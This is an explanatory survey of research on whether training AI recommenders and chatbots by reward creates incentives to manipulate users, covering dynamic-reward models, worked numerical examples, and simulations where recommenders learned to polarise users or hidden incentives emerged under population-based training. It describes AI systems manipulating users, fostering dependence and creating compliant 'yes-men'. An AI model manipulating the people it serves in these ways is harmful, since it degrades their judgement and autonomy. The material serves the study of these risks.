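# Whether optimisation favours manipulating users, and whether training can penalise irreversible influence

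## What counts as influence, manipulation and irreversible change

Many everyday AI systems learn from signals from their users. A recommender system, the software that picks the next post or video, learns from clicks and watch time, and a chatbot learns partly from ratings of its answers. Either can score better by serving its users well or by changing them, for instance by making them more dependent, more irritable or easier to predict. AI safety researchers study the second route because a system might find it even if no designer intended it to, and because some changes in a person are hard to reverse. Some of these researchers have proposed penalising influence during training.

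### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action and then gets a numerical score called the reward. Training adjusts the system so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The developers choose the score, and it need not correspond to anything the system wants or feels.

Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose what to do in each situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a function from what the system observes, plus some randomness, to a decision. For a video recommender, the observations might be a viewing history and the time of day, and the decision is the next video. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

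Developers also have to choose the horizon, which is the number of successive rewards that count when they evaluate an action. With a horizon of H steps, training pushes up the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where rᵢ is the reward after step i. With a horizon of one, a recommendation gets credit only for the click it earns immediately, whereas with a horizon of a thousand, it also gets credit for clicks weeks later, including clicks that happen because the recommendation changed the user's tastes.

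Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe this chain in terms of a user state, meaning the beliefs, preferences and emotions from which a person evaluates what the system does. A post shown today changes that state, which then affects the system's later reward. They point out that a recommender cannot make someone addicted in one step, but a capable system optimising over many steps could do so gradually.

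Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are often trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of the model's output, typically by picking the better of two answers. Developers fit a second model to those judgements to predict how a person would score an unrated answer, then train the language model to raise the predicted score. The reward is therefore a prediction of approval, and people sometimes approve of wrong answers. Carroll and colleagues discuss the authoritative tone that language models often take even when they are mistaken. One possible explanation is that confident wording fooled the raters, and training then reinforced it.

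### Influence and persuasion

Influence is any difference a system makes to what a person believes, wants, feels or does, compared with what would have happened without it (the baseline). A weather app influences anyone who takes an umbrella because of it. A feed also influences someone if it keeps her interested in gambling videos when she would otherwise have grown bored of them, even though nothing about her visibly changes.

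El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. In persuasion, the target could, at least in theory, resist the attempt to shape their beliefs or actions. Persuasion includes rational persuasion, which uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They give the example of a fitness coach who mixes the two by citing the proven benefits of exercise and also shaming clients about their bodies.

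Other writers use "persuasion" differently. Carroll and colleagues reserve it for influence that the person knows about and accepts, which makes it the opposite of manipulation. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) uses "AI persuasion" for any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anybody intended the change. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not want to convince him of that.

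Loose definitions make measurements of manipulation hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts any significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", and reports success rates of 82.2% to 98.8% for six models. Those figures are evidence that the models can change opinions, but they don't separate the change due to good arguments from the change due to tricks.

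### Four axes of manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. There is little agreement beyond this definition, and Carroll and colleagues map the disputes along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Everitt and colleagues formalise this as a condition on all the policies that maximise reward, so an incentive is a property of the training set-up. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to the trained system itself if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. Covertness is how unaware the person is of the way the system is trying to change them. Harm is the damage done, usually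 judged by whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted.

Suppose a recommender trained on watch time steers a viewer into a forty-part series. By part twenty she has lost interest, but she carries on because stopping would feel like wasting the hours she has already spent. (Carroll and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate the sunk cost fallacy.) The recommender has an incentive to influence her this way, because her extra hours count as reward. The influence is also covert, since she knows that the app recommends videos but not that it favours this series because people find it hard to quit. Whether this harms her is less clear and may depend on the series, as she might regret a month of celebrity gossip but be grateful for the push to finish a language course.

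The recommender may have had no intent. Training could have produced this policy just by strengthening a link between "long series" and "many hours watched", without the system representing her boredom or her reluctance to quit. If so, this was not manipulation under a definition that requires all four axes, but it was under one that requires only that the recommender exploited her judgement.

An incentive can also exist without the system acting on it. The system may have too little data, training or capacity to discover the behaviour, or training may settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would score higher. Manipulation can also occur without such an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing from the novels and internet text it learned to imitate. Carroll and colleagues still expect a significant share of the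 manipulative behaviour learned in practice to come from training incentives.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a test for intent by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Suppose a recommender shows posts that make a user angry, and suppose she were now certain to become angry whatever it showed. If the recommender would then have no preference for those posts over others, it was showing them to make her angry. If it would still prefer them because they earn clicks regardless of her anger, the anger looks more like a side effect. Running such a test requires some access to what the system predicts and values, which no one can read directly from many trained systems. Carroll and colleagues report no consensus on how to measure intent.

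Manipulation may not require intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) describes Michael Klenk's view that manipulators are negligent, in that they influence people while disregarding whether their method shows those people any reason to do what the manipulators want. This account still concerns the manipulator's state of mind, but it applies to trained systems more easily than an account based on scheming, because a reward based on clicks is the same whether the user clicked for a good reason, a bad one or none. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), however, defends intent as a useful criterion because it separates a system that manipulates once by accident from one that does so systematically.

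People also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably necessary, arguing that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The claim about coercion is the weak part of this argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are visible to their targets, and most people would call them manipulative but not coercive. The same would apply to a companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off. It seems safer to treat covertness as a warning sign than as a requirement. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* takes roughly this view, that more covert influence is more manipulative on average,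 with exceptions.

Harm is the most political axis, because someone has to decide which changes in a person are bad. Some researchers try to avoid that decision by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would count software as manipulative if it chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. Such software needs an incentive to change what the student believes in order to be useful.

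### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from how the influence works, from outcome harm, which comes from its result. Manipulation causes process harm because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, whatever the result. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. An honest chatbot may use good evidence to convince someone to eat more healthily, and that person may go on to develop an eating disorder. Someone may follow sound advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing about the child's allergy.

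Conversely, a manipulated person may end up better off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that later opens up new careers for her. Many philosophers would say that the manipulation still counts morally against what the teacher did, though the benefit may outweigh it.

What one measures or bans depends on whether one looks for harm in the process or in the outcome. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) assess both, measuring separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift. They contrast this with Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to focus on process, partly because outcomes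 depend so heavily on the individual (counting calories helps one person and endangers another who is already underweight) and partly because they see wide agreement that manipulative processes are wrong. That agreement is limited, since philosophers have argued for years over which psychological mechanisms make a nudge (a deliberate small change in how a choice is presented) manipulative and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have reached no consensus.

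### Irreversibility

None of these definitions includes how long a change lasts. Burtell and Woodside come closest when they cite older research on persuasion to point out that a person may seem convinced but show no persistent change in behaviour. A penalty on irreversible influence must account for both how long a change lasts and what happens when somebody tries to reverse it.

Irreversible influence is a change the person cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty, after the system stops acting. Irreversibility is a matter of degree and has three parts.

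How reversible a change is depends partly on how long it lasts on its own. A bad mood after an unpleasant post may pass within hours, whereas a false belief about a vaccine can persist for years if nothing challenges it. Reversibility also depends on how hard the change is to undo. Correcting that belief might take a single conversation with a doctor, while breaking a habit of checking an app every few minutes might take months of effort. Some web designers exploit this kind of difficulty with subscriptions that are easy to start and laborious to cancel, a pattern known as the "roach motel".

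The third part is who can undo the change. Sometimes the person can do it alone, and sometimes they need a friend, a therapist or the company that runs the system. Covert influence is harder to undo, because people who don't know that a system changed them have no particular reason to try to change back. Influence that teaches people to distrust their own judgement is also harder to undo, because they need that judgement to notice the problem.

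One of these parts can be present without the others. A belief may last for decades and still change in response to one good counterargument. A chatbot may put someone in a panic that passes without help within an hour, but by then he has sent his savings to a stranger. Measuring only his state of mind a week later would miss the lasting financial loss.

Irreversible influence isn't necessarily wrong, either. Someone who has learned to read can't go back to seeing print as meaningless marks, and few would want to. Good teaching aims at changes that last without the teacher. A training penalty based only on permanence would therefore penalise the most valuable things a tutoring system does, but not a manipulative sales pitch whose psychological effects wore off overnight.

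### Two separate questions

Whether optimisation favours manipulation depends on which policies earn the most reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system that can easily change people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward will often depend in some way on what people do. The answer also depends on the time horizon and on whether ordinary training finds the highest-reward policies at all.

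Showing that optimisation favours manipulating users would not settle whether a penalty can prevent it, which is an engineering question. Developers who want to reduce the reward for each unwelcome change need to measure that change, choose a baseline to measure it against, and distinguish unwelcome changes, such as those caused by gossip, from welcome ones, such as learning a language. They could fail at any of these steps. Even where a system has no incentive to manipulate, a penalty could do harm by discouraging it from teaching people.

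## Why a lasting change in the user can repay its cost

A recommender usually loses some clicks at first when it tries to turn a user into someone who clicks more, because people tend to ignore or resent material they don't yet want. But once the user has changed, the extra clicks continue for as long as the change lasts. If training counts enough of these future clicks, they outweigh the early loss.

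Changing the user can increase the system's total reward only if the user's state affects the reward, the system's actions affect the user's state, and the system can bring about a state that yields more reward than the present one. The change also has to last long enough for the extra reward to outweigh any reward lost in producing it, and most of the uncertainty is about this last condition.

### A model in which the user can change

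The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. This works for chess, where checkmate counts as a win however the game went, but is a poor fit for people's preferences, which change.

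*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a fixed reward function. It defines a dynamic-reward Markov decision process as a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and Θ the set of possible user states. Each user state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the user in state θ, leads to world state s′ and user state θ′. An action such as showing a post can therefore change how the user will judge the next post.

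A person's "reward function" here means whatever the best available learning technique would infer about how she evaluates things at a given moment. It mixes her settled preferences with her moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, because current techniques can't separate them. The same person may have one reward function when calm and another when angry.

Once the user can change, somebody has to decide which version of her scores each step. Under what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, the version that exists at each step scores that step:

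U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this sum. Monday's click comes from Monday's user, and Friday's click comes from whoever she has become by Friday. (The paper also examines seven other objectives, which have problems of their own.)

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one user, Bob, who can be in one of two states, natural or influenced. He starts in the natural state, in which he dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state.

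Natural Bob scores the conspiracy content at −100. Influenced Bob now wants the content, so he scores it at +100 and doing nothing at −100. In a second example, which the paper describes as mathematically identical, doing nothing scores 10 per step when the person is unchanged. These numbers give the following totals.

| Steps counted | Never influence Bob | Influence Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
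| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Showing Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 reward at the first step, regains it at the second, and leaves the system ahead from the third step onwards. So at any horizon above 2, the policy with the highest real-time reward always shows him conspiracy theories, even though he objected when it started.

Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding Bob is better off with 800 units of satisfaction over ten steps than with 100 means adding up scores from two different versions of him as though both used the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute that assumption. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether natural Bob could protect himself by making his objection larger in proportion to the horizon. Influenced Bob could then inflate his own scores in return, and the two would never settle on stable numbers.

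This dispute matters for deciding whether the influence was wrong, but not for whether training rewards it. Training a system to maximise the sum pushes it towards changing Bob even if the sum doesn't measure his welfare.

### The natural course of preferences and Theorem 1

Generalising from Bob requires an exact baseline. The paper uses the natural evolution of preferences, which is the probability distribution over the sequence of user states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … when the system always does nothing. Users can still change a great deal under natural evolution, because people get bored with hobbies and argue with friends whether or not an app is running. A policy influences the user if it produces a different distribution over these sequences.

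An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the user. If at least one of those policies lets her develop as she naturally would, there is no incentive under this definition, although training might still produce a different policy that influences her.

The definition also covers side effects. Suppose developers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to unsettle its users. Every optimal policy would change the users, so the system would have an influence incentive under this definition. It would not have one under the older definition by Everitt and colleagues, which requires that the system would gain by controlling the user's state directly.

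Carroll and colleagues define influence and the influence incentive by comparison with doing nothing, but it is hard to say what counts as doing nothing for a feed that has to show something. In one example, they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Theorem 1 concerns a simplified world with finitely many states, no chance events and two user states, original and changed. The user starts in the original state, and only a particular influence action, taken in a world state that the system can reach, moves her to the changed one. She can never go back. The theorem compares long-run average rewards per step, written r̄. If some policy π satisfies

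r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(π₀, without the change) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never change her, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof works because a one-off loss has no effect on a long-run average. Suppose the best policy that leaves the user alone averages 50 units a step, and another policy averages 60 once she has changed, but changing her takes months and leaves the system 10,000 units behind. The system then gains 10 units a step on the first policy and catches up after another 1,000 steps, and a larger loss would only delay this.

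Because the theorem assumes that the user can never go back, the system never has to give up reward for the same change twice. Few changes in real people are this permanent, since friends talk them out of it or they get bored. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so influence that wears off may still gain the system more reward than it loses. In the conspiracy example, Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing, so the assumption doesn't hold. Influence still gains reward overall because the content that keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist is also the content he now rewards. The system therefore receives a reward of 100 at each step for maintaining the change, which would otherwise lose reward.

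### How durable a change has to be

A small model can show how long a change in the user must last to be worth making. The model is the author's own and does not come from any of the works cited here.

Suppose that influencing a user costs c in the first step and earns g in every later step, while serving her honestly earns h in every step. Over H steps, influence brings in g(H − 1) − c and honest service brings in hH. Influence therefore wins if

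(g − h)(H − 1) > c + h

The left side is the extra reward per step, multiplied by the number of steps after the first. The right side is the cost of influencing the user plus the honest reward the system gives up while doing so. With c = 100, g = 100 and h = 50, the condition is 50(H − 1) > 150, so influence earns more when H is above 4. At exactly four steps, both routes earn 200. Setting h to 10 gives Bob's case, in which influence earns more from three steps on.

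The required horizon depends heavily on the gap between g and h. If the changed user is worth 60 per step instead of 100, influence beats honest behaviour, which earns 50 per step, only when the horizon is longer than 16 steps. If she is worth 50 or less, influence does not beat honest behaviour at any horizon.

Now suppose the change can wear off. After each step in which the system earns g, there is a probability d that the user reverts, and the system then has to spend a step, and c, on changing her again. On average a change lasts 1/d earning steps. One full cycle therefore takes 1 + 1/d steps and brings in g/d − c, which makes the long-run average reward per step

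(g − cd) / (1 + d)

This exceeds h only if d is below (g − h)/(c + h). With the same numbers as before, the threshold is one third.

| Chance of reverting per step | Average duration of the change | Average reward from influence | Reward from honest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permanent | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 81.8 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 66.7 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 3 steps | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 33.3 | 50 |

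So the change has to last more than three steps on average. This matches the earlier result, where the system needed more than three steps of earning reward after the push for a net gain. Training with a very long horizon doesn't help if the change keeps wearing off, because the system has to keep repeating the push.

The model assumes that renewing an influence on the user takes as much effort as creating it. Renewal could take less effort if an old habit returns easily, as smoking can for former smokers, or more if the user has become suspicious. The model also assumes that honest service has no lasting effects, although a user who learns to trust a reliable assistant may become worth more over time.

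### Lasting influence includes teaching

Theorem 1 applies to any kind of influence, including teaching someone to read. If a tutor is rewarded for a child's enjoyment, the tedious early lessons earn little reward, but afterwards the child can enjoy thousands of books.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and the system can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once she has energy. The case has the same structure and numbers as Bob's, yet many people who object to what happened to Bob would approve of the trainer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right behaviour, even if there is one. They leave Diana's case open because she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

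*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly treats preference change as natural, and focuses on large or rapid shifts that a system causes, especially if they leave the person worse off. By that standard, a case against a system needs more than evidence that it has an incentive to change people.

Maximising reward favours whichever reward-increasing change takes the fewest resources to make and maintain. Showing that optimisation favours manipulation in particular would require evidence that manipulative changes often take fewer resources, last longer or yield more reward than honest ones. The theorem doesn't make that comparison.

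### The cost of keeping a falsehood alive

Honest changes may often last longer, because when a system teaches someone something true, her later experience tends to confirm it. If the system instead convinces her that a useless supplement cures her headaches, it has to give her a new excuse each time they return. In the model, falsehoods that people can check have a high d.

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result in an economic model of an online platform. The platform offers a user one product at a time, priced at her current estimate of the probability that it is good. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their flaws don't show at first. The paper's examples include mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ. Bad news about the product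 then begins to arrive, and the first piece shows the user for certain that the product is bad.

The platform has data on similar users, so it knows which products are glossy for this one, and she doesn't realise that it knows. While a glossy product's flaws stay hidden, her opinion of it rises and the platform can charge more. If ρ is low, the platform sometimes pushes a glossy product even when she has a slightly higher opinion of another one that isn't glossy. It earns more than it would without the data, and she ends up worse off. If ρ is high, she discovers the flaws too soon for this to be profitable. The platform then earns more by steering her away from bad products, and both gain from the data.

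The rate ρ works much like d in the small model, except that the platform can't restore an illusion once bad news has exposed it. Acemoglu and colleagues derive their result from different assumptions, with no initial cost and with prices in place of ratings, so it gives some independent support to the claim that durability determines whether manipulation is worthwhile. They also find that adding a product makes users worse off when gloss lasts long enough, users initially know little about quality, and the platform already has enough products. The extra product gives the platform another chance to find something glossy. All of this is theory, and they report no estimate of ρ for any real product.

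The upkeep objection is strongest for claims that people test in daily life. It is weaker for beliefs about distant events, because a user may never encounter evidence about who really won an election abroad. Conspiracy theories can be especially durable, since believers may treat contrary evidence as part of the cover-up and may reinforce each other's beliefs without further effort from the model. Tastes and habits can't be proved false at all, so experience won't correct a liking for celebrity gossip the way it might correct a belief about a supplement. If the incentive to manipulate depends on how long the change lasts, it may therefore be stronger for changing what people want and do than for instilling false beliefs that they can easily check.

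### Users who leave

A changed user produces no reward after she deletes the app. Suppose, in the same illustration, that an honestly served user stays for 50 steps on average and produces a reward of 2,500. A changed user produces twice as much per step but stays for only 20 steps after the first push, so her total is 2,000 minus the initial 100, or 1,900. Influencing her therefore yields less reward than serving her honestly, provided that training counts the whole period. The two totals would be equal if she stayed for 26 steps.

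Whether people leave in time depends on what they notice and how far ahead they look. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to open a recommendation, while a more impulsive part of her decides how long she stays. She can therefore still refuse to open one, but she is a poor judge of when to stop. She also discounts future rewards, and the analysis centres on how much foresight she needs to align the algorithm with her interests.

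Users also have to recognise that something is wrong. In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues consider users who understand what the platform knows. In one possible equilibrium, these users treat any offer other than the product they already think best as a sign of manipulation, and the platform can't exploit its data at all. Real users may be less alert. According to a Brookings Institution summary of an earlier version of the work, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, it is unclear whether telling users about manipulation would change their behaviour much, or whether competing platforms would manipulate less than a single one.

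Another weakness of the objection is that influence can affect a user's decision to leave. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely man feel guilty about logging off raises his value per step and makes him stay longer. If the lasting change is dependence, accounting for the chance that users leave can strengthen the incentive to create it.

### The changed user has to be worth more

All these calculations assume that the changed user pays better than the original one. If influenced Bob scored everything at −100, as in a variant that Carroll and colleagues mention, the system could still change him but would never gain by it. Plenty of changes are like this. A news app that makes its readers despair of politics may find that they stop reading the news. (Clickbait that raises clicks today and erodes trust tomorrow raises the separate question of how far ahead training looks.)

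A higher reward doesn't mean that the person approves of the influence, though. In another of the paper's examples, the original user scores doing nothing at 5 and the influence action at 0. Once changed, she scores them at 25 and 20. In both states she would prefer that the system did nothing. But the changed user scores both actions higher, and she reverts if the system stops influencing her, so the policy with the highest real-time reward keeps doing so until the last step.

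Something similar could happen with satisfaction ratings. If users in a certain mood give five stars to whatever they see, a system might learn to put people in that mood, even by means they dislike. Not every metric will reward making users easier to please. If a company earns money from renewed subscriptions, for example, these users might cancel as readily as they give high ratings. Whether the change in users raises the metric is an empirical question for each product and metric.

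### People who agree to anything

Changing a user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy could be worth the effort under almost any metric. Stuart Armstrong, in his AI control post *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, considers an AI that is told to satisfy human preferences but can also alter them. It could look for the goal that is easiest to satisfy and then turn the human into someone who wants it. Armstrong calls the result an engineered fanatic.

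One proposed test for manipulation is to rescale the possible human goals in the AI's reward, so that a different goal becomes the easiest to score well on. If the AI can't influence people, the rescaled rewards are all equivalent. If it can, each version leads it to make the human fanatical about a different goal. So if small changes in the reward lead to large differences in what the human ends up wanting, that is a sign of manipulation.

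The test fails if the AI turns the human into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. A yes-man is useful under many different rewards, so the AI would produce the same kind of person in each case and the designer would see no suspicious variation.

In the cost model, a system that turns a user into a yes-man incurs the cost c once, and can then redirect that person at little further cost whenever its reward changes. Designers may therefore be unable to remove the incentive by choosing a slightly better metric, because a compliant user would score well on that one too.

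In a short argument about very powerful systems, Armstrong assumes that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give people almost any values. Present-day products have weaker tools, and making a user thoroughly compliant has a drawback for the company, since she may comply just as readily with suggestions from a competitor's chatbot or a sceptical relative. The change is most valuable to the company if she complies only with its system. That could happen without drastic intervention, for instance if someone gets used to accepting an assistant's advice because it is usually good.

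### Whether the outcome is inevitable

*The Frictionless Double*, a 2026 essay, makes the much stronger claim that optimising a model for its users will "inevitably" produce one that feels ideal and scores as helpful but works completely against their long-term development. On its account, training on satisfaction removes friction, including the disagreement and discomfort through which people sometimes grow. If a company optimises for retention or sales, the user's resistance becomes an obstacle that the system learns to remove.

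The author also argues that users can't penalise a change they can't see. Each conversation seems fine by itself, and nobody has a record that would show their own judgement slowly declining over two years. This is a good reply to the objection that people will leave, and it fits the platform model, in which manipulation works because the user doesn't realise what the platform knows.

The argument falls well short of showing that the outcome is inevitable. The author, who says they are not a researcher, offers personal observations but no model or data, and by the end of the essay says only that the outcome is "probably going to happen". Even the formal results depend on conditions that can fail. The changed user has to yield more reward than the original, the change has to last long enough to make up for what the system gives up to produce it, training has to count enough of the later reward,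 and the system has to discover the strategy. An assistant that flatters its users may lose them to one that gives better answers, particularly in work such as programming, where bad advice soon causes visible errors.

The essay's claim is more plausible for products whose effects are slow and hard to check, such as companionship or advice about relationships. Someone who asks a chatbot every evening whether she was right to argue with her husband gets no clear signal when the advice is bad. She may never connect the advice with how the marriage goes, and even if she does, she can't know how it would have gone without the chatbot.

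## How far ahead the system is trained to look

If influencing users increases total reward only when training counts enough later reward, developers could try counting less of it. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increases his recommender's reward only from the third step on, so a version that maximised only the next click would leave him as he is. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works in general. Carroll and colleagues cite papers that recommend keeping systems myopic, so that training counts only the immediate reward, and others that describe systems whose reward can increase by influencing people within a single step. They reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon, which don't all work in the same direction.

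### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a change in a user takes at least twenty steps, a system with a horizon of ten can't complete it within the period that training evaluates. This applies to slowly wearing down someone's preferences and to teaching them a difficult concept, so a short horizon removes some good influence along with the bad.

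A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for the reward lost in exerting it, as in Theorem 1. But it can also take in later losses that a shorter horizon leaves out. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement today than an honest one, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so she engages less from then on. As an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose a trusting user is worth 10 when she sees clickbait and 6 when she sees an honest article. Once she is disillusioned, those values fall to 3 and 1, and her trust never returns.

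| Steps counted | Clickbait at every step | Honest articles at every step | Honest articles, then clickbait at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 37 | 60 | 64 |

A one-step system shows clickbait immediately and keeps showing it once the user is disillusioned, because its reward of 3 is still higher than the alternative's 1. A system that counts rewards over two or more steps does better by starting with an honest article.

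As the last column shows, if training ignores everything after a fixed step, the best policy is to show the clickbait at that step, because the later loss of trust doesn't count. But a system that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, never reaches a final step, so it would postpone the clickbait indefinitely.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon works against clickbait because disillusioned users eventually click less. If a headline misinformed readers without making them click less, the reward would not reflect the harm at any horizon. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive, and that developers face a different trade-off in each domain.

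### A recommender that learned to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes an early simulation of a far-sighted recommender, which offers a simulated user 30 political articles in a row. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns a reward when the user clicks. Each user has a separate probability of clicking on articles from each kind of source. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

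The researchers added one rule for how recommendations change users. An article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a limit of 75%. They based this rule loosely on studies finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. They trained it on five users, ranging from strong left to strong right, then tested it on each for 10,000 episodes. For most of the first quarter of an episode, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and their clicks revealed what kind of user they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the remaining half it showed them left-wing articles, which they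 now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to polarise the centrist, on whom the rule had no effect. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training population.

The recommender could learn to polarise users only because the researchers had designed a setting where doing so was possible and increased its reward, so the result is evidence about the learning algorithm and very little evidence about people. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network versions common in industry have no such guarantee and might have learned a harmless policy instead.

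The recommender's advantage was also small. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with the source that had received the most clicks, achieved similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising strategy although a less polarising one earned about as much reward. It might equally mean that developers could give up the strategy without losing much reward. The comparison can't settle this, because the crude policy's ten steps of random recommendations will also polarise users a little by accident.

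Kasirzadeh and Evans blame manipulation on the combination of foresight and a reward based on engagement. They suggest splitting a recommender into parts and letting those that serve other interests, such as content creators' interests, look ahead, but not the part that represents the user's engagement. Developers would then need to be sure that the engagement part is short-sighted.

### Short-sighted learners and far-sighted selection

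*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this is harder than setting the horizon to one. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, for example in who visits a news site or what those visitors like. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the learner doesn't act on it. Myopic training is one way to hide the incentive, but it still exists, and a different training procedure may reveal it.

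Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects averages −½ per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation here stands for unwanted influence, because the agent gives up reward now to get more later. An agent trained only on its present reward should therefore defect.

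With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. This selection forms an outer loop around each learner's own training, the inner loop. The inner loop still used only the present reward, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate.

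An agent that happened to cooperate was benefiting from its own earlier cooperation when the outer loop compared scores, so it ranked higher and the outer loop copied it. Nobody had changed the reward, and no single learner had planned ahead. Larger populations made this more likely because they more often contained an unusually cooperative agent. Shorter intervals between comparisons also made it more likely because they gave the outer loop more chances to select.

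Some agents failed the test with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning with a horizon of one step, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The cause was a correlation in the data. An agent tends to repeat its last move, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and scores 0, while most of its defection follows defection and scores −½. Cooperation can then look about as good as defection, even though defecting always earns more at the current step.

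Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article this user will click and puts it at the top. Seeing an article type raises that user type's interest in it. Users who like the top article become more likely to return and the others less likely, so the recommender affects both what its users want and which users visit. They ran 20 trials with population-based training, whose outer loop selected for accurate predictions, and 20 without it.

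Selection made the predictions more accurate, and users' interests moved faster and further from where they had started. The mix of users also changed faster, typically ending with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Some of this happened without selection too, because the researchers had built the site so that recommendations change people. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, selection was associated with less change in users than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and with more change only above 60%. The less accurate recommenders apparently couldn't exploit the opportunity to influence users.

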